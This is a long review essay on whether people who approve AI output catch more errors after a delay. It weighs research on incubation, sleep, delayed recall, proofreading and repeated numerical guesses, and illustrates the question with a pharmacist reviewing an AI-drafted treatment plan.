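# Does extended human deliberation catch errors in AI output that fast AI review misses?

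## Experiments on setting a problem aside

People who sign off on AI output, which means approving it for use, sometimes notice a mistake hours or days after first reading it. Extended deliberation, or thinking about the same output over hours, days or weeks with breaks, may therefore catch errors that a quick check misses. But a second look straight away, or another check by an AI model, might have found the same mistakes. Some of the evidence comes from experiments on incubation, which means setting an unsolved problem aside and returning to it later.

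Psychologists took the word "incubation" from Graham Wallas, who divided creative work into preparation (conscious effort on a problem), incubation (leaving it alone), illumination (the answer arrives) and verification (checking it). Wallas relied on the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of his own discoveries, written nearly thirty years after them. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, rightly distrusts such reports, since the famous stories of Coleridge composing *Kubla Khan* in a dream and of Kekulé dreaming the benzene ring are false. Laboratory experiments give better evidence on whether a break helps.

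### The basic experiment

Participants all work on the same problem for a fixed time. Some then switch to an unrelated task, such as a crossword or a set of anagrams, before returning to the problem for a second fixed period. The control group spends the same total time on the problem but works without a break. The incubation effect is how much better the break group does than the control group.

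Holding active time (the minutes people actually spend working on the material) equal matters a good deal for sign-off, because a reviewer who catches a mistake on Thursday that she missed on Monday has had both a break and a second look. A second look on Monday afternoon might have worked just as well.

These experiments use two kinds of problems. Insight problems have a single answer, which the solver usually reaches by seeing the problem differently. The Remote Associates Task is a related word task in which the solver looks for the one word that goes with "cottage", "blue" and "mouse" ("cheese"). Divergent problems have many acceptable answers. For example, participants list unusual uses for a brick, and the experimenter scores how many they produce and how rare those uses are.

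Most of these experiments are short. An older one by Silveira, described in *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving*, is closer to working life. Her participants had to join short lengths of chain into a closed necklace without exceeding a budget for opening and closing links. The obvious method, linking the chains end to end, costs too much. Thirteen minutes after participants ran into this problem, Silveira interrupted them with a brief questionnaire. The control group then went back to work, while the others left for four hours before resuming on the same sheet of paper, which still had any notes they had made. Later researchers treat the result as evidence that a break from this puzzle raises the chance of solving it.

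In another variant, the break comes immediately after the instructions, before anyone has started on the problem. This helps to distinguish between the explanations.

### Why a break might help

Forgetting is the explanation with the most direct support for why breaks help. A solver's first approach is often wrong but keeps coming back to mind while she works, which psychologists call fixation. A break lets the wrong approach fade. If so, breaks should help most when something misled the solver at the start. Gilhooly describes an experiment that tested this using word problems with either helpful or misleading hints. People who failed took breaks of different lengths, then tried again and were asked to recall the hints. Those who had forgotten a misleading hint were more likely to solve the problem, and people forgot more after longer breaks.

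Segal doubted that anything needs to fade for a break to help. He showed participants a parallelogram lying across a square and asked for the sum of the two areas. The sum is easy to find once one sees the figure as two right-angled triangles that slide together into a rectangle. Participants worked until they felt stuck, spent 4 or 12 minutes on a crossword or browsing newspapers, and then had up to six more minutes on the problem. The break helped, but neither its length nor its content made a difference. Segal concluded that turning one's attention away is enough. His result counts against the claim that longer breaks are better, although comparing 4 minutes with 12 is weak evidence about breaks lasting days.

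A rival account is that the mind keeps working on the problem while attention is elsewhere. A break taken before starting the problem tests this, because the person has no wrong approach to forget. In Gilhooly's laboratory, people who took the break before listing unusual uses did better than people who took it partway through, and both did better than people who took none. The two accounts also predict different effects from the task that fills the break. If unconscious work draws on the same mental resources as conscious work, a filler task that resembles the problem should remove the benefit. If forgetting is responsible, a similar task should help by crowding out the bad approach. Gilhooly reads his own experiments as favouring unconscious work, and *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious*, from 2026, goes further and proposes a covert search that is analytic and directed at a goal.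 According to the review *Creativity*, however, the known influences on the effect cannot separate unconscious work from relaxation, forgetting or a simple change of mental set.

A more mundane possibility is that people keep thinking about the main problem, such as finding uses for a brick, when they are supposed to be doing a filler task, such as anagrams. If so, they should do worse on the filler task. Researchers rarely checked this until Gilhooly's group compared people doing the filler task during a break with people doing it on its own, and found no impairment. The group also looked at eight correlations between filler scores and later scores on the main problem. The average was slightly positive (0.11), but it should be negative if people were secretly working on the main problem. Gilhooly thinks researchers can safely discard this explanation.

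Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, interrupted 85 people during a filler task of about 15 minutes to ask what they were thinking about. Mind wandering that people were aware of was associated with better results on easy word puzzles they had already tried. Mind wandering without awareness was associated with worse results on new puzzles of moderate difficulty. Neither kind affected how well people listed unusual uses. The findings are patchy, and because all 85 people took the break, the study can't separate any effect of the break from the effect of trying again. The results still allow that conscious thought during a break could help. A short break spent on anagrams is also a poor model of a reviewer who has an evening to think.

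The remaining explanation is chance. An unsolved problem may leave a person alert to anything that bears on it, so that a remark or an object met during the break supplies the missing piece. If so, people should solve more problems after a break among relevant things than after one in a bare room. In laboratory breaks, the experimenter chooses what people see, so they are unlikely to come across a useful cue by chance. If such cues matter, these experiments may understate the benefit of returning to a problem after a week of ordinary work, when a reviewer reads other documents and talks to colleagues, any of which might contradict what she approved. The four explanations are compatible, and a long break could involve all of them.

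### How large the effect is

Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, pooled 117 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.29. Here d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of scores within a group. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, pooled 195 effect sizes from 52 studies and found a somewhat larger average of d = 0.393 (95% confidence interval 0.253 to 0.533).

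With d = 0.393 and bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen person who took a break would do better than a randomly chosen person who worked straight through about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if breaks had no effect. On the same assumption, a break would raise the share of people who solve a puzzle from 50% to about 65%, or from 20% to about 33% for a harder puzzle. With Sio and Ormerod's smaller estimate, those shares would rise to 61% and 29% instead. A gain of this size would be worth having if breaks had no drawbacks, but many people would still fail with or without one.

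These averages cover very different tasks. Sio and Ormerod found that breaks help more with divergent problems than with insight problems, whether verbal or visual. Longer preparation before the break increased the gain, which gives some support to the idea that a reviewer has to engage properly with the material before a break can help. Demanding tasks during the break reduced the gain. For verbal insight problems, light activity during the break helped more than rest, which surprised them.

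The evidence is less clear on what people should do during the break. Liu and colleagues found that mental load during the break made no consistent difference, and Segal found the same. In a much-discussed experiment, Baird and colleagues found an improvement only in people who did an undemanding task, not in those who rested or did something harder. Du and colleagues list later experiments by Steindorf and colleagues and by Murray and colleagues that used a similar task and found no advantage for it.

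The evidence on hints is even less clear. Liu and colleagues report that the effect depends on the type of cue and stands out where cues were misleading, which would fit the forgetting account. But they describe the average there as "stronger and more negative" and also read it as a sign that breaks foster unconventional thinking. Those two statements are hard to reconcile, so the result should carry little weight either way.

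Unpublished experiments are another reason for doubt. Small studies are easier to publish when they find a striking result, so an average of published studies tends to overstate the effect. Neither Sio and Ormerod nor Liu and colleagues give an average corrected for this in their summaries. The confidence interval in the 2024 analysis doesn't account for it either, because it assumes that the studies collected are a fair sample. Related research on decisions has shown how much such a correction can shrink an effect.

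### Complex decisions and unconscious thought

In 2004 the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis proposed that people make complicated choices better if they stop thinking about them. His theory was that unconscious thought can handle much more information than conscious thought, so a few minutes of distraction should lead to better choices than a few minutes of deliberation. Newspapers and broadcasters turned this into advice to sleep on big decisions.

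People in these experiments judge options that someone else has given them, which is closer to reviewing than inventing uses for a brick is. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) ran a large version of the standard task with 399 students. Each student saw four cars or four apartments, each described by twelve properties that appeared one at a time for two and a half seconds. The best option had nine good properties, two middling ones had six each, and the worst had three. Every student made one choice after three minutes of word-search puzzles and another after thinking it over. Half had to think for the full three minutes, and half could stop when they liked. The researchers used the settings that believers in the effect had identified as the most favourable.

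Students picked the best option 61.9% of the time after distraction and 58.2% after deliberation, a difference well within what chance could produce. Six earlier experiments by supporters of the theory had together shown 62% after distraction and 31% after deliberation. The new data were nearly eight times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of the size those experiments implied.

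Nieuwenstein and colleagues then pooled 61 comparisons from the literature, including their own. The raw average slightly favoured distraction (g = 0.15, on a scale much like that of d). Of the 61 results, 45 were not statistically significant, 12 significantly favoured distraction and 4 significantly favoured deliberation. Those 12 came from small studies. When the team added ten results that seemed to be missing from the deliberation side, the average fell to 0.018, effectively zero. An earlier meta-analysis of 92 studies, by supporters of the theory, had estimated the effect at about 0.22, and Gilhooly cited that figure as evidence for immediate incubation. The figure is now weak evidence, although his own experiments with unusual uses do not depend on it. Researchers have been slow to accept that the effect is doubtful. Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022)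 shows that publications on the theory declined slowly after 2011 while citations kept rising.

Like distraction, deliberation did not help. Students who could stop thinking when they liked did so after 23 seconds on average, and those who had to think for three minutes chose no better. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people formed an opinion while reading the descriptions and mostly kept it, whether they were then distracted or deliberated. Those who deliberated may only have searched their memories for reasons to support it.

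This finding weakens the case for extended deliberation, since a reviewer who has reached a verdict on first reading is in much the same position as the students. But during the three minutes, the students saw only the names and pictures of the options and could not reread the list of properties. A reviewer can reread the AI output, and rereading may well be how reviewers catch errors late.

### Sleep and dreams

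Some of the more striking recent results come from studies of sleep, where the break is long enough to resemble a reviewer's night between two readings. Westerberg, Fickle and colleagues (2024), in *An afternoon nap facilitates analogical transfer in creative problem solving*, gave students eight problems with their solutions, then eight new problems that looked different but could be solved with the same ideas. After a two-hour break, the students returned to the problems they had failed. Those who napped (28 people) solved 43% of them, and those who stayed awake (30 people) solved 15%.

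The gap is large in percentage terms, but each student had only about three unsolved problems left, so it amounts to less than one extra solution per person. The two groups started out level and remembered the earlier solutions equally well (about seven of eight), so Westerberg and colleagues argue that sleep helped people notice the resemblance between old and new problems. They credit rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage best known for vivid dreams, because time spent in it predicted success. But nappers who reached REM sleep did not do reliably better than those who did not (48% against 40%). Westerberg told Dolan (2025), in *A short nap boosts problem-solving by strengthening hidden connections*, that she was surprised that so little REM sleep, about 13 minutes on average, seemed to make a difference.

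The comparison has three weaknesses. The students who stayed awake left the laboratory and did as they pleased. The researchers dropped six people from the nap group for failing to sleep properly, which weakens the random assignment. Everyone took a break, so the experiment cannot show that either napping or staying awake is better than continuing to work on the problem.

Other laboratories have looked for a benefit of sleep and not found one. Schönauer's group reported this in *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* (2018). In 2026, *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* described an experiment in which people attempted a riddle before and after a 90-minute break. REM sleep changed which ideas they connected with the riddle and weakened strong associations that led nowhere, but on its own it did not make them more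 likely to solve it. This matters for the fixation account because it shows that a wrong association can weaken without the person finding the right answer.

In *Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving* (Sanders and colleagues, 2019), 57 people tried puzzles in the evening while a different sound played for each. While they slept, the experimenters replayed the sounds for half of the puzzles they had failed, as cues. The next day, people solved 32% of the cued puzzles and 21% of the other puzzles they had failed. Each person was tested on both sets, so differences between people cannot explain the gap. *Sleep Facilitates Problem Solving With No Additional Gain Through Targeted Memory Reactivation* (Beijamini, Valentin and colleagues, 2021) used a video game puzzle and found that sleep helped but the cues added nothing.

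Ken Paller's group at Northwestern University has since tried the method on dreams. For *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Morris and colleagues, 2026), the group recruited 20 people, nearly all of whom often have lucid dreams, in which the sleeper knows she is dreaming. The researchers asked them to keep working on a puzzle if they heard its soundtrack in their sleep. The sounds brought the puzzles into people's dreams. In the morning, participants solved 30% of the cued puzzles and 22% of the others, a difference too small to trust in a group of this size.

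The main finding comes from a comparison the team made afterwards. The 12 people who dreamed more about cued puzzles than uncued ones solved 40% of the cued puzzles and 20% of the uncued ones (p = 0.046). The other eight showed no benefit. Across the whole group, people solved 42% of the puzzles that appeared in their dreams and 17% of those that did not, but researchers cannot assign dreams at random, and people may dream about the puzzles they were closest to solving. Deliberate effort within the dream does not seem to explain the benefit. People solved one of the nine puzzles they dreamed about while lucid and six of the thirteen that appeared in ordinary dreams, though these numbers are too small to support firm conclusions.

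Professor Kounios said in The Washington Post's *Why your most creative ideas may come after a night of sleep* that sleep "might be the most powerful way to increase creativity", but he asked to see the experiment repeated. Konkoly and colleagues claim less, saying they do not know whether dreaming about a puzzle is better than spending the same time on it awake.

### From puzzles to sign-off

There is decent evidence that people stuck on a puzzle do somewhat better after a break. Does this also apply to a reviewer who has approved a piece of AI output?

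The most serious obstacle to applying these experiments to review is that participants nearly always knew they had not finished. Segal waited until they felt stuck, and Westerberg and Konkoly gave back only the problems that people had failed to solve. A reviewer who has signed off believes the work is finished, which weakens the proposed mechanisms to different degrees. Unconscious work presumably needs an unfinished task. Even the supporters of unconscious thought told participants beforehand that they would have to choose later, and Nieuwenstein and colleagues excluded experiments that did not. Stray conscious thoughts about the problem need some lingering doubt to trigger them. A chance cue can still alert a reviewer who suspects nothing if it plainly contradicts what she approved, but she will probably miss a subtle hint.

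Of the explanations for why setting a problem aside helps, forgetting applies best to review. A reviewer may read a paragraph under a wrong assumption and, days later, no longer hold it. (A fresh session of an AI model, meaning a new run that sees the output but not the conversation that produced it, is different because it never made the first attempt.) But the break helps only if she opens the document again. In the incubation experiments, participants always return to the problem because the experimenter hands it back.

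A break may still help people who do not regard the task as open. In a study that Gilhooly describes, participants listed uses for a piece of paper and then went on to something else, not knowing that they would return to the task. They nevertheless did better after the break. This evidence is thin because participants could succeed by remembering uses they already knew, which is closer to delayed recall than to problem solving. Listing uses is also a task that nobody ever really completes, so it gives people no reason to think the answer is already right.

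Another difficulty is that breaks in this literature typically last only minutes: 3 in the decision experiment, 4 or 12 in Segal's, and 15 in Du's. Du and colleagues chose 15 because earlier reviews suggested that it was long enough to show an effect and that overly long breaks could reduce performance. The naps and Silveira's four-hour break were longer. In the dream study, people retried their remaining puzzles about ten days later, but there was no comparison group that had retried them sooner. These studies therefore provide almost no evidence about gaps of days or weeks.

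Finding fault with an answer is also a different task from producing one. In Wallas's scheme, checking is a separate fourth stage that comes after incubation. The incubation effect is also largest for divergent problems, where more ideas mean a higher score. Setting the work aside might therefore help a reviewer think of ways an output could fail, but it is less clear that it would help them notice a specific error, such as a wrong sign in one line.

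Two kinds of experiment come close to testing evaluation, and the results of both are discouraging. In the decision studies, people judged options, and distraction gave them no advantage once the missing results were accounted for. Brodt and colleagues, whose work Westerberg and colleagues summarise, used change-detection puzzles, in which people look for a difference between two pictures. This task is about as close to error-finding as this literature gets, and neither sleep nor a break spent awake helped.

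No published incubation experiment appears to test the reviewer's situation directly. Such an experiment would have people approve material containing planted errors, send some of them away while others looked again at once, give both groups the same amount of working time, and count the errors each group found. It would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who comes back from a break merely more suspicious will flag more correct passages as well as more real errors. Puzzle experiments can mostly ignore false alarms because a wrong guess at a matchstick puzzle does no harm. Research on proofreading the same text again after two weeks is closer to the reviewer's task than any of the puzzle experiments.

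## Experiments on remembering more after a delay

A reviewer can miss an error because she does not think of a fact she knows while reading, then remember it the next morning. Psychologists have studied this kind of delayed recall, called reminiscence, for over a century. In reminiscence, a person fails to recall an item on one memory test but recalls it on a later one, without studying it again in between. People also lose items from one test to the next. When they gain more than they lose, their total recall rises, which is called hypermnesia. A reviewer can benefit from reminiscence without hypermnesia, because one recovered fact can expose an error even if she remembers less overall than she did the day before.

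### From Ballard's poems to recent replications

In *Obliviscence and reminiscence*, Ballard (1913) tested schoolchildren on poetry they had learned. When he tested them again days later, they could recall lines they had missed the first time. But in 1932 Frederic Bartlett reported that his readers recalled a prose passage less well each time he asked.

Interest revived in 1974, when Erdelyi and Becker asked people to recall the same material several times in a row. *Effects of Visual Imagery Ability on Hypermnesia for Pictures and Words* reports that the number of pictures people recalled grew over the attempts, but the number of words did not. Erdelyi and Becker made everyone fill a fixed number of lines, guessing if necessary, so a growing willingness to guess could not explain the increase. In 1978 Erdelyi and Kleinbard spread the attempts over about a week, and people continued to recall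 more pictures over days. David Payne reviewed 172 studies in 1987. According to *Hypermnesia and the Role of Delay between Study and Test* (Wallner and Bäuml, 2018), he found that 96% of experiments with simple pictures showed hypermnesia, compared with 46% of those with word lists.

Wallner and Bäuml also ran four experiments and counted gains and losses separately. Students studied a list and then took three tests, a few minutes apart. The first test came minutes, a day or a week after studying. The table gives average numbers of items for the three experiments in which students wrote down whatever they could remember, with no pressure to guess.

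| Material | Delay before first test | Recalled at first test | Recalled at third test | Gained between first and second | Lost between first and second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 words | 3 minutes | 22.0 | 22.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 44 words | 24 hours | 14.5 | 16.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 44 pictures | 3 minutes | 27.6 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 44 pictures | 24 hours | 19.0 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 60 pictures | 11.5 minutes | 27.3 | 28.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
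| 60 pictures | 1 week | 12.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Students tested on words after three minutes gained about one word and lost about one, so they showed reminiscence without hypermnesia. Totals rose more after a long delay because students lost fewer of the items they had already recalled, not because they recovered more forgotten ones. Wallner and Bäuml think this is because recalling something after a day takes effort, and effortful recall strengthens a memory. In the remaining experiment, where students had to fill all 60 lines, the rise after a week was too small to be reliable (15.3 to 16.0).

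The gains column matters most for a reviewer who hopes to remember a missed fact. The gains are modest, at one or two items per attempt from lists of 44 or 60.

### Repeated attempts and elapsed time

As with incubation, people who take a break usually also make another attempt. Roediger and Payne, in *Hypermnesia*, separated the two by showing 60 pictures to 120 undergraduates and varying both how long they waited before their first test and how many tests they took. Waiting longer made no difference to how much they recalled on the first test. Among people tested equally long after seeing the pictures, those who had already taken more tests recalled more. But the longest wait was only about 18 minutes, too short for anyone to forget much.

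The total time people spend trying to remember may matter more than the number of attempts. In *The role of recall time in producing hypermnesia*, Roediger and Thorpe compared people who took three short tests with people who took one test as long as all three together. The two groups recalled equally many different items. This suggests that a reviewer who kept trying to recall more about a problem in one sitting would do as well as one who came back to it later, if both spent the same amount of time actively trying. Wallner and Bäuml note that later experiments by Neil Mulligan have repeatedly challenged this equivalence, so it may not hold in general.

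Longer gaps between attempts can reduce recall. *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing* attributes most of the disagreement between Ballard and Bartlett to timing. People improved when tests followed each other closely, even on the folk tale Bartlett had used, but forgot when the intervals were long. The kind of material made little difference, which is some reassurance that results from lists apply to documents.

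One experiment suggests that time alone can sometimes help people remember more. In *The repetition of errors in recall*, Laming (2022) describes how 30 people were shown 90 magazine advertisements from nine product groups. Each session tested them on a different product group, so earlier tests could not have given them practice on the later material. According to *Recall of advertisements after various lapses of time*, people made complete matches of brand, picture and slogan more often after an hour than after half an hour, and more often still the next morning. But the general trend was downwards, and the participants chose their answers from a list on a screen. They may also have become better at the test itself. Wallner and Bäuml's students, who had no list to choose from, recalled about a third fewer items after a day than after three minutes.

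### Words that arrive late

An everyday example of reminiscence is forgetting a name at dinner and remembering it later in the car. In a 1991 study, Deborah Burke and colleagues had younger and older adults keep a diary of such episodes for four weeks. The participants eventually found nearly all the missing words. They found some by deliberately searching or asking someone, but many came to mind after they had stopped trying, especially among older adults. One weakness of diaries is that people may forget to record words that never came to them. People may also still be half searching without noticing, so when they report that a word came unprompted, it means only that they were not aware of a prompt.

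A reviewer who has signed off usually doesn't know that something is missing, unlike someone who is stuck on a puzzle or has a word on the tip of their tongue.

One laboratory experiment more closely resembles reading at a steady pace. Hirsch, Kliegl and Bäuml (2026), in *Boosting hypermnesia with a cued-recall test format*, had students study 15 words, then showed them the first letter of each word for six seconds, in random order, and repeated the whole list until they had gone through it three times. After a 30-minute delay, students gained 2.1 words and lost 0.6 between the first and second rounds, then gained 1.1 and lost 0.4 between the second and third. Recall therefore rose by about 15 percentage points, compared with the usual two to five in this literature.

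Hirsch and colleagues suggest that students often thought of a word just after its letter had left the screen, and remembered it until the letter appeared again. When another group saw all the letters at once and could answer in any order, the rise was only 3 points, about the same as with no letters. The timed letters had also made the first round worse, so much of the gain may be recovery from a hurried start. Hirsch and colleagues argue against this explanation because the groups that started higher had ample room to gain as much but did not. Either way, a reviewer who moves through an output line by line may not think of the relevant fact until two paragraphs later. Going back over the document, even the same afternoon, would give her a chance to use it.

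### Judging one's own memory later

A delay also makes people better at predicting what they will remember. In 1991 Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky had students learn word pairs and rate how likely they were to recall the second word of each pair when they later saw the first. Students made some ratings immediately after studying a pair and others some minutes later. Nelson and Dunlosky scored how well the ratings separated the pairs students later recalled from those they did not, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Immediate ratings scored about 0.38 and delayed ratings about 0.90. Psychologists call this the delayed judgement-of-learning effect.

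The usual explanation is that a pair the student has just read is still in mind, so every pair feels memorable. A few minutes later she has to try to recall the answer, and her success or failure is good evidence of how she will do next time. Dunlosky and Nelson later found that the advantage largely disappears if people see both words while they judge. Barbara Spellman and Robert Bjork objected that the prediction is partly self-fulfilling, because successfully recalling a pair strengthens the memory of it. Their objection affects how to interpret the size of the effect, but a failed attempt is still evidence about later recall.

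No one in these experiments was checking a document, so applying them to review is an extrapolation. Immediately after reading, a reviewer may feel that she has checked everything because it is all fresh in her mind. If she puts the output away and asks herself an hour later how she knows the dosage is right, she may remember looking it up. If she remembers only that the paragraph read smoothly, she knows to check the dosage again. She should ask before she reopens the document, since having the text in front of her is like seeing both words of the pair. She may still forget a check she made, and questioning herself won't reveal a risk she never considered. The method also requires a gap of minutes, not days.

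### What forgetting takes away

To catch an error after a delay, a reviewer has to recall a fact that contradicts the output and remember enough of the output to notice the contradiction. The delay may help her recall the fact, but she steadily forgets the output.

In the table above, students who waited a week recalled 12.4 of 60 pictures at their first attempt, against 27.3 for those who waited 11.5 minutes. Two further attempts recovered fewer than three of the roughly 15 pictures lost over the longer wait. According to Macmillan's psychology textbook, memories also gradually shift from specific to general, and people fill in details by inference and guesswork. In *Remembering the forgotten*, people recalled more items over successive tests but got worse at putting them in order. A reviewer might therefore remember every step of a procedure but forget which step the AI model had put first,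 and so miss a mistake in the order.

Late recollections are also less trustworthy. After a week, Wallner and Bäuml's students listed an average of 15.0 correct pictures and 5.9 they had never seen at their third attempt. *That's not what you said the first time* compared items that people reported consistently with items that first appeared at a second test. The consistent items were right 91% of the time and the new ones 72%. In a second experiment, the figures were 87% and 69%. On these figures, a fact first recalled a day later is still more likely right than wrong, but it needs to be looked up.

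People can also remember their own mistakes as if they were the original. Laming reanalysed an experiment in which participants saw objects of different colours on a shop-window shelf, and then had to say what had gone with a given colour, object or position. When a colour cue let them repeat a wrong answer they had just given, they repeated it in full 51 times out of 72, though chance would have produced almost none. Similarly, a reviewer who misread a sentence on Monday may recall her misreading on Thursday and find nothing wrong.

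Testing oneself soon after learning something slows forgetting. Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students either reread short science passages or try to recall them. Students who reread the passages did better on a test five minutes later, but those who recalled them did better on tests two days or a week later. A reviewer who summarised an output from memory before signing off might therefore remember more of it, and so be more likely to notice if a fact they learned later contradicted it.

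A pharmacist might approve an AI-drafted treatment plan on Monday for a patient who takes simvastatin for cholesterol. The plan adds the antibiotic clarithromycin for a chest infection. Clarithromycin can raise simvastatin to levels that damage muscle. The pharmacist knows this, but she doesn't think of it while she is checking the antibiotic dose against the patient's kidney function. On Tuesday, another patient taking a statin complains of muscle pain, and she remembers the interaction.

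By then she recalls only "a statin and an antibiotic". If the antibiotic was azithromycin, a close relative, the danger is much smaller, and if the plan paused the simvastatin for the week, there may be no error. She can check both in a minute by reopening the plan, so the lost detail does little harm once she is suspicious. Forgetting that the patient took a statin would have done more harm, because Tuesday's complaint would not have reminded her of anything. Even if she catches the error, the patient has already taken a day's tablets.

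Software that searched a drug database on Monday would have found this interaction at once. Search would also remove most of the advantage of delay described in this section, because that advantage comes from people slowly recalling facts that are already written down. Payne and Roediger's *Hypermnesia occurs in recall but not in recognition* offers some support for this: people who had to recall words improved over three tests, while people who only had to recognise them did not. Search helps less when the reviewer remembers something that was never recorded, or when two facts are on file but nobody has reason to connect them. Suppose the patient had mentioned in the corridor that she takes St John's wort, a herbal remedy that interferes with many medicines, and no one had noted it. A drug database would list the remedy, but nothing in the plan would prompt anyone to look it up, and the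 pharmacist might remember her remark only on passing a health-food shop. An AI system that retrieved random pairs of stored memories in the background could make the same kind of chance connection, provided that someone had told it she takes the remedy.

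## Experiments on judging or proofreading the same thing twice

A reviewer can also find a missed error by reading the output again. The closest laboratory test of whether waiting helps is a pair of proofreading experiments from 1993. Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life and later looked for errors such as "student like" in place of "student life". They checked their own essay, another student's essay after reading a clean copy, or another student's essay they had never seen. They did this 20 minutes after writing in the first experiment and two weeks after writing in the second.

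After 20 minutes, students found fewer errors in their own essays than in essays that were new to them. But they found more errors in another student's essay if they had already read the clean copy. From the two-week experiment, the researchers concluded that writers do badly on their own text because they know it extremely well, and that having written it probably does no further harm.

If so, writers should get better at spotting their own mistakes once they have forgotten some of the wording. This indirectly supports the old advice to set a draft aside before checking it. But the length of the wait differed between two separate experiments, and the wait came between writing and checking, whereas a reviewer's comes between one check and the next.

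A person reviewing AI text did not write it, so she starts without the author's handicap, unless she has worked through so many drafts that she knows the text as well as an author would. On a second reading, she is more like the students who had already read another student's essay. Their advantage may not carry over to her, because they had first read a correct version, so an error could stand out as a change, while she rereads the same text that contained the errors she missed. No group in the 1993 experiments read the faulty text first and then checked it again.

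Two eye-tracking experiments published in 2022 cast doubt on the idea that people are worse at proofreading their own writing. In the first, students did no worse on their own writing than on other people's. In the second, students studied their own text until they were overfamiliar with it, but their disadvantage was still small enough to be due to chance. If authors have little or no disadvantage, waiting before proofreading can do little to reduce it.

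In the same experiments, students overlooked wrong words more often than misspellings, and errors in small grammatical words more often than errors in content words. Language models seldom misspell anything, so the errors in their text are probably harder for reviewers to catch. Students who spent longer proofreading found more errors, which suggests that active time matters, although careful students may simply read more slowly and also notice more.

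### Two guesses from one person

Numerical guesses are easier to study than proofreading because every guess has a measurable error. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked, without warning, for a second, different guess at each answer, from one group immediately and from another three weeks later.

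Vul and Pashler squared each error, which gives large misses more weight, and averaged the squares over the eight questions. When people guessed again immediately, averaging their two guesses cut the squared error from 555 for the first guess alone to 508. When they guessed again three weeks later, averaging cut it from 542 to 447. In percentage points, the typical miss fell from about 23.6 to 22.5 in the immediate group and from 23.3 to 21.1 in the delayed group. People became more accurate without learning anything new, and the delay appeared to double the gain.

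Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven, 471 in the immediate group and 140 in the delayed one. They registered their methods and analysis in advance, so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the best result. Averaging again helped in both groups, but the advantage of waiting did not replicate. The gain over the first guess was 50 after three weeks and 48 with no wait (p = 0.858). The data were about 13 times as likely if the delay made no difference as under the alternative they tested.

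The table compares the two experiments. The last two columns show the percentage by which averaging the two guesses reduced the squared error, relative to the first guess's squared error and to the mean of the two guesses' squared errors, respectively.

| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of both | Reduction against first guess | Reduction against mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
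| Original, no gap | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8% | 15% |
| Original, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 18% | 22% |
| Replication, no gap | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8% | 10% |
| Replication, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 10% | 16% |

The last column looks kinder to delay, and a little algebra explains why. If the two guesses have errors a and b, then

((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4.

The average of two guesses can therefore never be less accurate than the two guesses are on average, and its advantage grows the more they differ. After three weeks the guesses differed more in both experiments. But in the replication, much of that difference came from second guesses getting worse. They were 26 points worse than the first guesses with no gap and 72 points worse after three weeks. The previous column is the relevant one for someone who already has a first judgement and wants to know whether returning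 to it will improve on it.

Steegen and colleagues were surprised not to find the effect, so they also compared the average with the second guess. On that comparison, the delayed group did gain significantly more than the immediate group (121 against 73). The original data showed the opposite pattern, with a significant advantage for delay when the average was compared with the first guess but not with the second. Steegen and colleagues call the evidence mixed and note that they had not planned the extra comparison. The two groups in the replication also differed in more than timing. The immediate group worked in a supervised room, while the delayed group answered online, and 60 of its 231 members did not return for the second session.

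In all four rows, second guesses taken alone were worse than first guesses. This may be partly because the instructions made people change their answer even when they still believed it. Even so, the result gives reviewers a reason not to assume that their latest impression is the right one. Averaging works for numbers because it uses both guesses. The nearest equivalent in review is to keep every concern from both readings and check each one against the source.

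How people make their second guess also matters. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) point out that averaging improves on the first guess only if the second moves in the right direction and not too far. If the answer is 50 and the first guess was 45, the second must lie between 45 and 65. A person who guesses afresh will tend to meet this condition, because a guess that was too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one. In their worked example, where the person's guesses centre on the truth, the average beats the first guess 64% of the time. If she starts from her first guess and picks a direction at random, the average beats it only 44% of the time.

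They then ran nine experiments with 8,465 people, some of whom had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. This question made people more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme than the first, in the same direction. That reduced, and sometimes reversed, the benefit of averaging the two guesses for most questions, because their correct answers were not extreme, but it increased the benefit for questions with extreme answers.

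A different instruction, tested by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig, has worked better. They told people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new estimate based on the changed assumptions. This increased the gain from averaging the two estimates. If a one-minute prompt can make someone's second judgement less like her first, she may not need to wait three weeks to forget how she reached the first one.

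### A million guesses in Dutch casinos

Outside the laboratory, the evidence for waiting is stronger. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, the Dutch chain Holland Casino invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a large transparent container. In 2013 it held 12,564 imitation pearls. The closest guess won or shared €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed all 1.2 million entries. About 60,000 people a year entered more than once.

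People guess large numbers in multiples (half as many, twice as many), so the researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale. They compared the squared error of the average of a player's first two guesses with the average of the two guesses' squared errors (last column of the table above). Averaging the guesses reduced the error by 16 to 18% when players entered both at the same moment, and by about 30% when the guesses were more than five weeks apart.

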